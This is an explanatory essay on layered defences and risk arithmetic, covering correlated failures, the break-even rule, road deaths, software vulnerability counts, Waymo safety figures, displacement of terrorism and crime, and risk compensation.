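The same multiplication applies when several defences stand between a threat and the harm. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers that a threat would have to get through to cause human extinction. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows enough people to survive and recover. Their formula for the probability of extinction from a particular threat is:

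p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, p is 0.1%.

Halving any of the three probabilities halves p to 0.05%, whether we lower c from 10% to 5%, g from 20% to 10% or e from 5% to 2.5%. But equal absolute cuts have unequal effects. Taking 4 percentage points off c lowers p to 0.06%, while the same cut lowers p to 0.08% if made to g and to 0.02% if made to e. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend comparing relative changes, by asking which of the three probabilities we could halve the most times with the resources available.

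The weakest layer may not be the best one to strengthen. If a large asteroid hit the Earth, the catastrophe would almost certainly be global, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues doubt much could be done about it at that stage. They would instead spend money on deflecting asteroids and securing food production. More generally, they suggest that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. This seems right for asteroids, but a layer can also be weak because nobody has tried to strengthen it, and then the first steps might be cheap.

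Diminishing relative returns are a reason to spread spending across layers. Suppose the first million dollars spent on any layer halves its probability of failure, the second million removes a third of what remains, and the third removes a quarter. Spending $3 million on one layer would leave a quarter of the original risk, while spending $1 million on each of three layers would leave an eighth.

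A small budget may still be best spent on one layer. Suppose the returns on prevention are the same as before, but the first $1 million spent on response removes only 30% of its probability of failure, and resilience is even harder to improve. The first $2 million should then go to prevention, where the first million removes 50% of the probability of failure and the second removes 33% of what remains. The third million should go to response, because it would remove only 25% in prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise conclude that funding all three layers tends to be best only when the total budget is fairly large.

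They acknowledge that their model leaves out interactions between layers. In a pandemic, for example, travel restrictions might slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. Lowering g would then raise e, so halving g would no longer halve the total.

### When layers fail together

The formula p = c × g × e doesn't require the layers to fail independently, because g and e are conditional probabilities. Each describes how a layer performs against the threats that got past the earlier layers. People often multiply failure rates measured by testing each layer alone, which does assume independence.

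Suppose 1,000 attacks meet two filters, each of which misses 10% of attacks when tested alone. If the filters fail independently, 100 attacks get past the first and 10 get past both. If they miss exactly the same attacks, 100 get past both, so the second filter adds no protection.

Most real cases probably fall in between, because some attacks are harder to stop than others. Suppose 800 of the attacks are easy to stop and 200 are hard, and each filter misses 5% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Within each group, the two filters fail independently.

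| | Easy attacks | Hard attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| First filter misses | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Both filters miss | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Each filter still misses 10% of attacks when tested alone, but 20 attacks get past both, twice as many as independence would predict. The second filter misses 20% of the attacks that reach it, because most of those are hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula, which builds on earlier work by Eckhardt and Lee:

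joint failure rate = first failure rate × second failure rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two filters tend to miss the same attacks. Here it adds 1 percentage point to the 1% expected under independence, giving 2%. It can also be negative. If engineers design the second filter to stop what the first one misses, the two together can miss fewer attacks than independent filters would.

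Correlation also means that equal relative improvements no longer have equal effects. If the first filter improves enough to stop every easy attack, its misses fall by 40%, from 100 to 60. But the number getting past both filters falls by only 10%, from 20 to 18, because the second filter was already stopping nearly all the easy ones. If the first filter instead misses half as many hard attacks, its misses fall by only 30%, from 100 to 70, but the number getting past both filters falls by 45%, from 20 to 11.

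Software engineers have tested the independence assumption. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran every version on the same million test cases.

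The programs were very reliable individually, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 test cases, about ten times the 126 or so we would expect if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The students had worked separately but made some of the same mistakes. Four of them, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson say that their result might not apply to other programs and doesn't make using several versions pointless.

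In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems instead of students. Forty-eight programs, in three programming languages, passed the initial screening. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million test cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake, which appeared in programs by different AI systems and in all three languages.

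Majority voting still cut average failures by 66%, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

The launch program is a single task, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve AI models. Programs by different models failed in more varied ways than programs by the same model, but they still failed on the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

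The same problem could affect the methods developers use to make AI systems safe. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten methods that each fail 10% of the time, where harm occurs only if all ten fail. The probability of harm is 1 in 10 billion if the methods fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together, which is worse than relying on one method that fails 1% of the time.

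Dung and Mai then check seven real methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, and tentatively conclude that the methods share many weaknesses. For example, if making a system safer makes it perform worse, a developer under pressure may skip several methods at once. A sudden jump in AI capabilities could also take systems beyond the level at which several methods work. The analysis is theoretical, so it can't measure how strongly the failures are correlated.

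Even a rare weakness shared by every layer can stop harm from falling below a certain level. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 attacks get past any layer of the usual kind, and each such layer independently stops 90% of the others. On average, 109 attacks succeed with one layer, about 19.9 with two, 11.0 with three and 10.1 with four. The layers remove 89%, 82%, 45% and 8% of the attacks that remain, and a fifth layer would remove less than 1%. These percentages shrink so fast that their sum stays finite however many layers are added, and the number of successful attacks never falls below 10.

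A different kind of layer could reduce successful attacks much more, even if it were weaker in general. One that stopped only half of all attacks, including half of the 10 that defeat the other layers, would cut the number succeeding from 10.1 to about 5. Dung and Mai say researchers should often favour such methods over more reliable ones that share the weaknesses of existing defences.

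## Why can total harm rise while a defence stops a larger share of it?

A defence lowers the harm per occasion, but the number of occasions can grow. Suppose the bank's filter now misses 5 of every 100 fraudulent payments instead of 10, but the number of attempts triples. The filter then misses 15 fraudulent payments for every 10 it missed before.

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
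| Attempted fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share the filter stops | 90% | 95% |
| Payments stopped | 900 | 2,850 |
| Payments that get through | 100 | 150 |

The filter now stops a larger share of fraud attempts, and more than three times as many in total, but the number of successful frauds still rises by half.

The bank's losses also depend on the size of each payment. If the average stolen payment was $200 before the upgrade and $100 after it, losses would fall from $20,000 to $15,000 despite the extra frauds. Total harm is the product of three quantities:

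total harm = exposure × probability of harm per occasion × severity

Severity is the average harm done when harm occurs. After the upgrade, the bank's total is 3,000 × 5% × $100, or $15,000.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a defence cuts the average harm per use by a fraction r while use grows by a fraction g. The new total is the old total multiplied by (1 + g)(1 − r), so total harm falls only if:

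(1 + g)(1 − r) < 1

If a defence cuts harm per use by a fraction r, growth in use cancels the cut when use reaches 1/(1 − r) times its old level. An 80% cut leaves a fifth of the harm per use, so total harm returns to its old level when use is five times what it was (g = 4, or growth of 400%).

| Cut in harm per use | Use that cancels the cut |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 times the old level |
| 50% | 2 times |
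| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Increasing a defence's cut in harm from 90% to 95% adds only 5 percentage points, but it doubles the amount of use the defence can offset. The bank's upgrade made this change, halving the share of attempted payments that got through. Its r is therefore 50%, and it could have offset a doubling of attempts but not a tripling.

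In the rule, r is the reduction in harm, which can be smaller than the reduction in incidents. If a safety measure halves the number of accidents per use but the remaining ones are 50% worse on average, harm per use falls by only 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). Total harm would then return to its original level if use grew by a third.

Whether the defence is worth having depends on its counterfactual effect, not on the trend in total harm. Successful frauds at the bank rose by 50, but with the old filter, 300 of the 3,000 attempts would have succeeded, so the upgrade prevented 150 frauds. With no filter, all 3,000 would have succeeded, so the filter as a whole prevented 2,850. A manager who looked only at the trend might scrap a filter that was preventing thousands of frauds, and a salesman who quoted only the 2,850 could hide the fact that customers were losing money more often. (These figures assume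 that the filter didn't affect how many attempts criminals made.)

### A century of road deaths

American roads are a well-documented case because the government has estimates of both exposure and deaths going back to 1900. The figures below come from a Federal Highway Administration table, *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026).

| Year | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths |
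|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | 122 | 16.98 | 20,771 |
| 1972 | 1,260 | 4.41 | 55,600 |
| 2014 | 3,026 | 1.08 | 32,744 |
| 2024 | 3,294 | 1.19 | 39,254 |

Between 1925 and 1972, the road death rate per mile driven fell by 74%, but deaths rose to 2.7 times the 1925 number. Between 1972 and 2014, the rate fell by 76% and deaths fell by 41%. The relative reductions were almost the same, but miles driven grew about tenfold in the first period and only 2.4-fold in the second. The rate would have had to fall by about 90% in the first period to keep deaths from rising.

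The statistician Reuben Smeed described the earlier pattern in 1949. Using data from 20 countries, Smeed found that as vehicles multiplied, deaths per vehicle fell but deaths per person rose. The formula, now called Smeed's law, is:

deaths per year = 0.0003 × (vehicles × population²)^(1/3)

If the population stays the same and the number of vehicles grows eightfold, deaths double even though deaths per vehicle fall by 75%. In the break-even rule, this is 8 × 0.25 = 2.

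The formula fits road deaths in the United States well for 1925 and 1972, but not for 2014. From the number of registered vehicles and a population of about 116 million in 1925 and 210 million in 1972, it gives about 19,000 and 52,000 deaths, each within 7% of the actual number. For 2014 it gives about 89,000, when the actual number was under 33,000. Deaths per person have also fallen in many other countries where car ownership kept growing, so Smeed's law describes only one stage in the history of driving.

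American road deaths peaked in 1972. The first big drop came in 1974, when fuel was short and the country had just adopted a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Driving fell by 2.5% that year and deaths by 16%. Deaths then climbed back above 51,000 by 1979 before a longer decline began.

The CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999) credits a campaign that began with two federal laws in 1966. Carmakers added head rests, seat belts, shatter-resistant windscreens and energy-absorbing steering wheels. Road builders put up guardrails, better lighting and poles that break away when a car hits them. States later enforced laws on drink-driving and seat belts, and belt use rose from about 11% in 1981 to 68% in 1997.

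Safer cars and roads were necessary for the decline in total deaths, but slower growth in driving explains when it began. From 1925 to 1972, miles driven grew by about 5.1% a year and deaths per mile fell by 2.8% a year. From 1972 to 2014, miles driven grew by 2.1% a year and deaths per mile fell by 3.3%. If deaths per mile had kept falling at the old pace after 1972, total deaths would still have dropped by about 28% by 2014. If driving had kept growing at its old pace, total deaths would have almost doubled, even with the faster improvement in safety.

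The CDC reports that the death rate per mile driven fell by 90% between 1925 and 1997 while miles driven rose tenfold. By the break-even rule, the number of deaths would have stayed the same. In the FHWA table, however, deaths doubled from 20,771 to 42,013 because miles driven rose about 21-fold, not tenfold.

The share of the 90% fall that came after the 1966 laws depends on whether we measure it in absolute or relative terms. The FHWA rate fell from 16.98 in 1925 to 5.50 in 1966 and 1.65 in 1997, so three quarters of the absolute fall came before the laws took effect. But the rate fell by 68% in the first 41 years and by 70% in the next 31, so relative progress was faster after the laws. The rate had also been rising in the early 1960s.

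Neither comparison shows the effect of the laws, because we don't know how the death rate would have changed without them. Americans would hardly have driven 3.3 trillion miles in 2024 if the roads had been as dangerous as they were in 1925. It would therefore be even more misleading to apply the 1925 rate to the miles driven in 2024, which gives about 559,000 deaths, and credit safety measures with preventing more than half a million.

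Road deaths rose again in the decade after 2014, by 20%, because miles driven grew by 9% and deaths per mile by 10%. Deaths peaked at 43,230 in 2021 and then fell 9% by 2024, even though people drove more.

### How many attacks can layered defences offset?

Exposure can grow much faster in computer security than on the roads, because an attacker with enough computers can make millions of attempts, while a person can drive only so many miles. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2025) calculates how many attacks a series of defences can withstand if AI makes each attempt different from the last.

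Suppose an attack must get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p. If the defences fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. The probability that at least one of N independent attacks succeeds is then:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

The part in brackets is the probability that one attack fails, and raising it to the power N gives the probability that they all fail. When L is small, the formula simplifies to L ≈ N × pⁿ, so the number of attacks that produces a given risk is:

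N ≈ L ÷ pⁿ

In Lohn's example, ten weak defences each fail 43% of the time. Against five attacks, the probability of at least one breach is about 0.1%. Ten more defences of the same quality would keep the risk at that level against about 23,000 attacks, roughly 4,600 times as many.

This is the break-even rule applied ten times. Each extra defence stops 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, so it offsets a 2.3-fold (1/0.43) increase in attempts. Ten of them offset an increase of (1/0.43)^10, or about 4,600-fold. Because the effects multiply, Lohn concludes that a few extra layers could compensate for enormous growth in attacks.

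The conclusion depends heavily on the defences being independent of one another, and on the attacks being so too. If the defences share weaknesses, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, ten more of them may offset far fewer attacks. Lohn notes that today's large automated attacks usually repeat the same technique, so if a target's defences stop one attempt, they tend to stop them all. A thousandfold increase in such attempts might add almost no harm.

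Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. Lohn considers an attacker who keeps trying each defence until it breaks, after which it stays broken. The average number of failed attempts needed to get through all of them is:

n × (1 − p) ÷ p

If each defence fails 43% of the time, an attacker who can beat them one at a time will fail about 13 times on average before getting past ten defences, and about 27 times before getting past 20. The ten extra defences therefore add about 13 failed attempts, although they would offset a 4,600-fold increase in independent attacks that each had to pass every defence.

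Extra layers help against such attackers mainly because each attempt gives the defender another chance to catch them. In another of Lohn's examples, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. The probability that anyone gets through undetected is just under 5%. Doubling the number of attackers would nearly double that probability, while doubling the detection rate would cut it to about 1 in 100 million. Lohn assumes that a defender who catches an attacker can see which defences were broken and repair them all, which would often be difficult in practice.

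### When attack and defence both get twice as good

Lohn counts attacks on a fixed set of defences. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) instead models a race between attackers and a defender over each software flaw. Attackers gather around a flaw until the defender finds and patches it, and the harm is the number of times they exploit it before the patch.

In their main model, attackers find a flaw independently but also attract one another, as might happen when someone shares a working method. Each attacker exploits the flaw once and leaves. The number of active attackers therefore grows at a rate equal to the rate at which each one attracts others minus the rate at which each one leaves. (Mathematicians call this a branching process, because each attacker can bring in more, who bring in more in turn.)

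The defender has to discover each flaw and then patch it. Discovered flaws wait in a queue, because new ones keep arriving while the team works on old ones. The effective patching rate is the team's capacity minus the rate at which new flaws appear. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if attackers grow more slowly than both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate.

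They then double the capabilities of both sides. The rates in the table are per unit of time.

| | Baseline | Both sides doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which each attacker attracts others | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Rate at which each attacker exploits the flaw and leaves | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Growth of attackers | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Discovery rate | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Patching capacity | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Rate at which new flaws appear | 0.80 | 0.80 |
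| Effective patching rate | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | unbounded |

At the baseline, the rates of discovery and patching both exceed the growth rate of attackers. After the doubling, patching still exceeds it, but attackers grow faster (0.55) than the defender discovers flaws (0.50). To get back to a finite number, the defender would need to discover flaws more than 2.2 times as fast as at the baseline.

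Attackers exploit each flaw only a finite number of times, because the defender eventually patches it, but the expected number of exploits is still unbounded. The defender patches most flaws after a limited number of exploits, but a few go unnoticed for a very long time. The chance that a flaw is still undiscovered shrinks at a rate of 0.50, while the expected number of attackers using it grows at 0.55, so the rare old flaws add more and more to the average. In reality the supply of attackers and targets would run out. Cosandal and colleagues also study a version in which attackers lose interest in a flaw over time, and in that version the average stays finite.

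The result also depends on which rates double. The model keeps two constant: the rate at which new flaws appear and the rate at which each attacker exploits a flaw and leaves. Attackers' growth therefore almost quadruples, because arrivals double but departures don't. If each attacker also worked and left twice as fast, the same formula would give about 7 exploits per flaw, compared with the original 34. If new flaws appeared twice as fast as well, every rate in the model would have doubled, and the same events would happen in half the time. The expected number per flaw would stay at 34, but there would be twice as many flaws in any given month, and so twice as many exploits.

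The example shows that harm can change even when both sides improve equally. We can't use it to predict whether AI will raise or lower harm in practice, because that depends on rates that nobody has measured well.

### A steady share of twice as many software flaws

The security firm VulnCheck counted over 100,000 newly recorded software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and that share has been stable.

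If the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4% while the number of flaws doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, gives totals of 48,150 flaws for 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 up to 13 November, though the two totals come from different counts. At 1.4%, there would be about 670 exploited flaws in 2025 and 1,400 in 2026.

The same confusion appears in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), which reports a June forecast of the number of flaws recorded that year. The actual number has since far exceeded the forecast. The article compares all recorded flaws to heavy rain, and the few that attackers use or soon will to the water that could flood a house. It then reports that the share of flaws needing fast action has held steady and the work of patching them has stayed flat. Both can't be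 true while the number of recorded flaws is growing, because a steady share of a growing total means more flaws to patch.

VulnCheck's own count of exploited flaws was 54% higher by mid-November 2026 than for all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) reports that VulnCheck found 884 flaws that attackers exploited for the first time in 2025, and Clubic reports that it had added 1,363 to its list in 2026 by mid-November. These counts equal about 1.8% of the flaws recorded in 2025 and 1.4% of those recorded in 2026, so by this measure the share fell while the number rose.

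These percentages aren't true shares because attackers also exploit flaws recorded in earlier years. CyberScoop reports that attackers exploited only 422 of the flaws published in 2025, or about 1%, within that year. The website Zero Day Clock tracks the numbers of recorded and exploited flaws but doesn't divide one by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue the official identifiers for flaws, which raises the number recorded without affecting the number exploited.

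Most of the rise in exploited flaws seems to have come in the second half of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that VulnCheck had listed nearly 500 by the end of June, which would leave more than 860 for the next four and a half months. This fits with The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026 as it did* (2026), which reported in July that the US government's list of exploited flaws showed no increase so far that year. By October, Google was reporting that exploitation had grown by almost 100%, according to Woollacott's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026). Someone who checked in July could reasonably have concluded that the many new flaws were harmless, and would have had to check again in the autumn to see the rise.

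Even a perfect count of recorded flaws wouldn't measure harm. A flaw exists before anyone records it, and finding it is often the first step towards fixing it. Google itself had found 401 of the 433 flaws it fixed in one update to its Chrome browser, according to The Business Times. The count also depends on record-keeping. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project gained the right to issue identifiers in 2024 and then assigned them to thousands of bug fixes. Help Net Security points out that people now use AI to write throwaway programs whose flaws are never recorded.

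The number of exploited flaws is a closer measure of harm, but it leaves out how often attackers use each flaw and how much damage they do. A list of exploited flaws has one entry per flaw, whether attackers used it on one computer or on thousands. Cosandal and colleagues cite a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against flaws in PaperCut, a print management program, and broke into at least 440 installations in 48 countries. Other attacks do no harm because they hit decoy machines, which VulnCheck runs to attract attackers. One decoy recorded an attempt to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaw appeared in a public database.

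To estimate total harm, we would need the number of attacks, the fraction that succeed and the average damage from each success, and neither count measures any of these.

### When do safer cars mean fewer crashes?

The break-even rule is easier to apply to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, because it publishes both its crashes and its mileage. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same 271.3 million miles, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 1,026 crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo.

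The figure of 841 is the counterfactual effect only if humans would otherwise have driven all of those miles. Some passengers might have taken a train or stayed at home, and Waymo's cars often drive empty between rides. A mile that doesn't replace human driving adds a small risk without removing any.

| Share of Waymo's miles that replace human driving | Human crashes avoided | Waymo crashes added | Change in total crashes |
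|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,026 | 185 | −841 |
| 50% | 513 | 185 | −328 |
| 18% | 185 | 185 | 0 |
| 10% | 103 | 185 | +82 |

Total injury crashes fall if more than about 18% of Waymo's miles replace comparable human driving. In general, the replaced share has to exceed 1 − r, where r is the fractional reduction in crashes per mile. Waymo's share is probably well above 18%. Even if its cars drove empty for 40% of their miles and half of the remaining miles were trips that nobody would otherwise have made by car, 30% would still replace human driving.

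The threshold is lower for worse crashes. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, so only 5% of its miles would need to replace human driving to keep these crashes from increasing. It hasn't yet driven far enough to give a separate figure for deaths.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, supports the main figure. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's injury-crash rate was 81% lower than human drivers' over about 50 million miles. For crashes serious enough that people would normally report them to the police, the reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. With a 35% reduction, more than 65% of Waymo's miles would have to replace human driving for total crashes to fall. In Austin, Waymo's rate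 was 4% higher than the human rate, so total crashes would have risen even if every Waymo mile had replaced a human one, though the Austin sample was small.

The word "comparable" also matters. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety*, notes that the human average in these comparisons includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and that Waymo's cars tend to use slower streets. If the people who switch to Waymo would have crashed only half as often as the average driver, the threshold doubles from 18% to 36%.

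Whatever Waymo's true effect on crashes is, it won't be visible in national totals for some time. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, according to the FHWA, and a 1% increase would add about 120 times the total distance in Waymo's analysis. National crashes could easily rise in a year even if every Waymo ride made its passenger safer.

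## Can people's and attackers' responses cancel a defence's benefit?

Exposure often grows for reasons unrelated to a defence, but the defence can also change it. Attackers may switch to another target or method, which economists call *substitution*. People who feel protected may take more risk, which is called *risk compensation*. Either response adds harm that would not have occurred without the defence, so it reduces the defence's counterfactual benefit.

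The *direct benefit* of a defence is the harm it would prevent if nobody changed their behaviour. The offset is the part of this benefit that responses cancel:

offset = harm added by responses ÷ direct benefit

net benefit = direct benefit × (1 − offset)

Suppose a bank's customers suffer 200 frauds a year, 120 by card and 80 by phone. A new check on card payments stops 100 of the card frauds, and some of the thieves switch to phone fraud.

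| Extra phone frauds | Offset | Card frauds | All frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20 | 100 |
| 30 | 30% | 20 | 130 |
| 100 | 100% | 20 | 200 |
| 140 | 140% | 20 | 240 |

Card fraud falls by 83% in every row, so a bank that counted only card fraud would think the check worked equally well each time, even though customers in the last row would have been better off without it.

Risk compensation works differently, because the defence still protects people on the extra occasions when they take risks. The invented town's smoke alarms halve the injuries from each fire, so that 40 injuries a year become 20. If residents grow careless and have 20% more fires, there are 24 injuries, an offset of 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. By the break-even rule, the offset reaches 100% only if fires double. With two and a half times as many fires, there are 50 injuries and the offset is 150%. In general:

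offset = fractional growth in risky occasions × (1 − r) ÷ r

If the alarms prevented 90% of injuries, a 20% rise in fires from carelessness would offset only about 2% of the benefit. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to cancel the benefit of a very effective defence. But a thief who switches to the phone avoids the card check altogether, no matter how good the check is.

### Metal detectors and hijackers

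American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before then, hijackers had seized more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide, according to *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003). The quarterly number dropped by almost 11 shortly afterwards and stayed down.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, tested whether the numbers of hijackings and other attacks shifted when a new policy began. They used quarterly counts of international terrorist incidents from 1968 to 1988 and a statistical model in which the number of attacks of each kind can depend on recent numbers of every kind. Sandler reports that the detectors were associated with 14 fewer hijackings a quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations.

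The extra hostage-takings alone give an offset of about 85%. Adding the assassinations raises it to about 135%, which would mean that the detectors increased the number of attacks. These figures leave out threats and incidents involving diplomats, which also fell, so the offset across all incidents was probably lower. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article about Enders's work, describes the substitution as one for one, with no change in the total.

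Counting incidents also leaves out how severe they are. Sandler considers the attacks that increased more harmful to society than the ones the detectors prevented. If so, the increase offset a larger share of the detectors' benefit when measured by harm than when measured by number of incidents.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, summarises a 2006 systematic review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley. They combined five studies of airport security and found an average of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per unit of time. The increase was 109% of the decrease, but the combined effect was not statistically significant, so the data fit either a small net benefit or a small net harm. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988 and probably counted many of the same attacks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement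 between independent studies. CrimeSolutions rates airport security "promising", but only for reducing hijackings.

These studies compare the years before and after a change, with no comparison group of unprotected airports. Anything else that altered terrorism in early 1973 could therefore look like an effect of the detectors. The yearly totals vary too much to resolve this. State Department figures in Sandler's paper show 264 international attacks in 1971, 558 in 1972 and 345 in 1973. Deaths fell from 151 in 1972 to 121 in 1973, then rose to 311 in 1974.

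Later findings are less uniform. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) used a different database and looked only at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. Some kinds of attack by these groups increased and others decreased, including some that the detectors did nothing to stop. *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2018) found no evidence that tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 had pushed attacks towards American targets abroad.

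Attackers can switch to targets close to the defended ones. After the United States fortified its embassies in October 1976, attacks on its diplomatic sites fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but assassinations of diplomats and military staff outside the protected compounds rose. Attackers can also change their timing. Sandler describes how terrorism increased just after the American air raid on Libya in 1986, as groups brought forward planned attacks, and returned to its old level within months. A government that looked only at the lull after such a burst might conclude that the raid had reduced terrorism.

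### How often does ordinary crime move?

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for example with better locks, lighting or cameras. From these evaluations they drew 574 observations of whether crime had moved to other places, times, targets or methods.

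Crime moved in 26% of these observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or among targets that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits. It can happen when offenders don't know how far the new protection extends. In the formula, this is a negative offset. A measure that prevents 100 burglaries in one street and another 10 in the next has an offset of −10%.

The 26% is the share of observations in which researchers saw some displacement, and it doesn't measure how much crime moved. To estimate that amount, Guerette and Bowers used the 13 studies with enough data to compare the change in the protected area with the change nearby. Where crime moved, the increase nearby was on average smaller than the reduction in the protected area, so most prevention projects kept at least part of their direct benefit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which advises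 police forces, recommends citing this research to critics who assume that crime always moves.

There is much better evidence on whether crime moves to the surrounding streets, where most researchers looked, than on some other kinds of displacement. Only 5% of the studies checked whether offenders had switched to a different time, and few followed offenders across a city. The studies would usually have missed a burglar who took up fraud.

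Still, burglars probably substitute less than hijackers do, because much crime depends on convenience. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43% said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary. A kidnapping may serve a terrorist group's political aim as well as a hijacking would, and the group can spend months preparing. Sandler therefore favours policies that reduce terrorists' resources, since a group with less money and fewer people has to cut back on attacks of every kind.

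### Do people drive less carefully in safer cars?

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that risk compensation had cancelled virtually all of the benefit of America's new car safety rules. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the required equipment, so the rules should have cut deaths by about 17%.

Some of Peltzman's data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. Drivers who felt safer and drove faster would produce this pattern. But Peltzman's offset also included safety equipment that car buyers would have chosen without the rules. That reduces the benefit of a law, but it isn't risk compensation.

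Pedestrians matter to the calculation because seat belts don't protect them. Suppose that crashes kill 80 people in cars and 20 pedestrians a year, and that belts halve the risk of death for people in cars. If driving stays the same, deaths fall from 100 to 60. If drivers have 10% more crashes, 44 people in cars and 22 pedestrians die, so deaths fall only to 66 and the extra crashes offset 15% of the benefit. Crashes would have to rise by two thirds to cancel the whole benefit, whereas they would have to double if only people in cars were at risk.

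Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the theory in 2003 with data on seat-belt use from US states, which had introduced belt laws at different times. They found that greater belt use reduced total road deaths, and found no significant evidence that it made driving more careless. But the reduction was clearly smaller than the government's road safety agency had estimated. Risk compensation is one possible reason for the shortfall. Another is that careful drivers, who would have had fewer serious crashes anyway, may have been the first to wear belts.

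*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, acknowledges that many studies since Peltzman's have found little or no risk compensation, but argues that the effect can't be zero everywhere, since drivers would surely take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. It cites especially strong evidence of a large effect in NASCAR racing, where going slightly faster gives a driver a much better chance of winning, whereas an ordinary driver would save only a few minutes. Studies may also miss a slow response, because drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits.

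On the evidence about ordinary driving, most or all of the benefit seems to survive drivers' responses. Peltzman's near-total offset looks like the exception.

### An AI laboratory that chooses its own risk

The same post sets out a model in which risk compensation can be complete, or worse. People outside an AI laboratory first do an amount of safety work, S. The laboratory then chooses C, which represents how capable its AI system is and how widely it releases it. The system either causes an existential catastrophe or proves safe, and the probability of survival is:

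P = e^(−C/S)

Survival becomes less likely as C rises and more likely as S rises. The laboratory values a catastrophe at 0 and survival at C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without the AI. It chooses C to maximise its expected value:

(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

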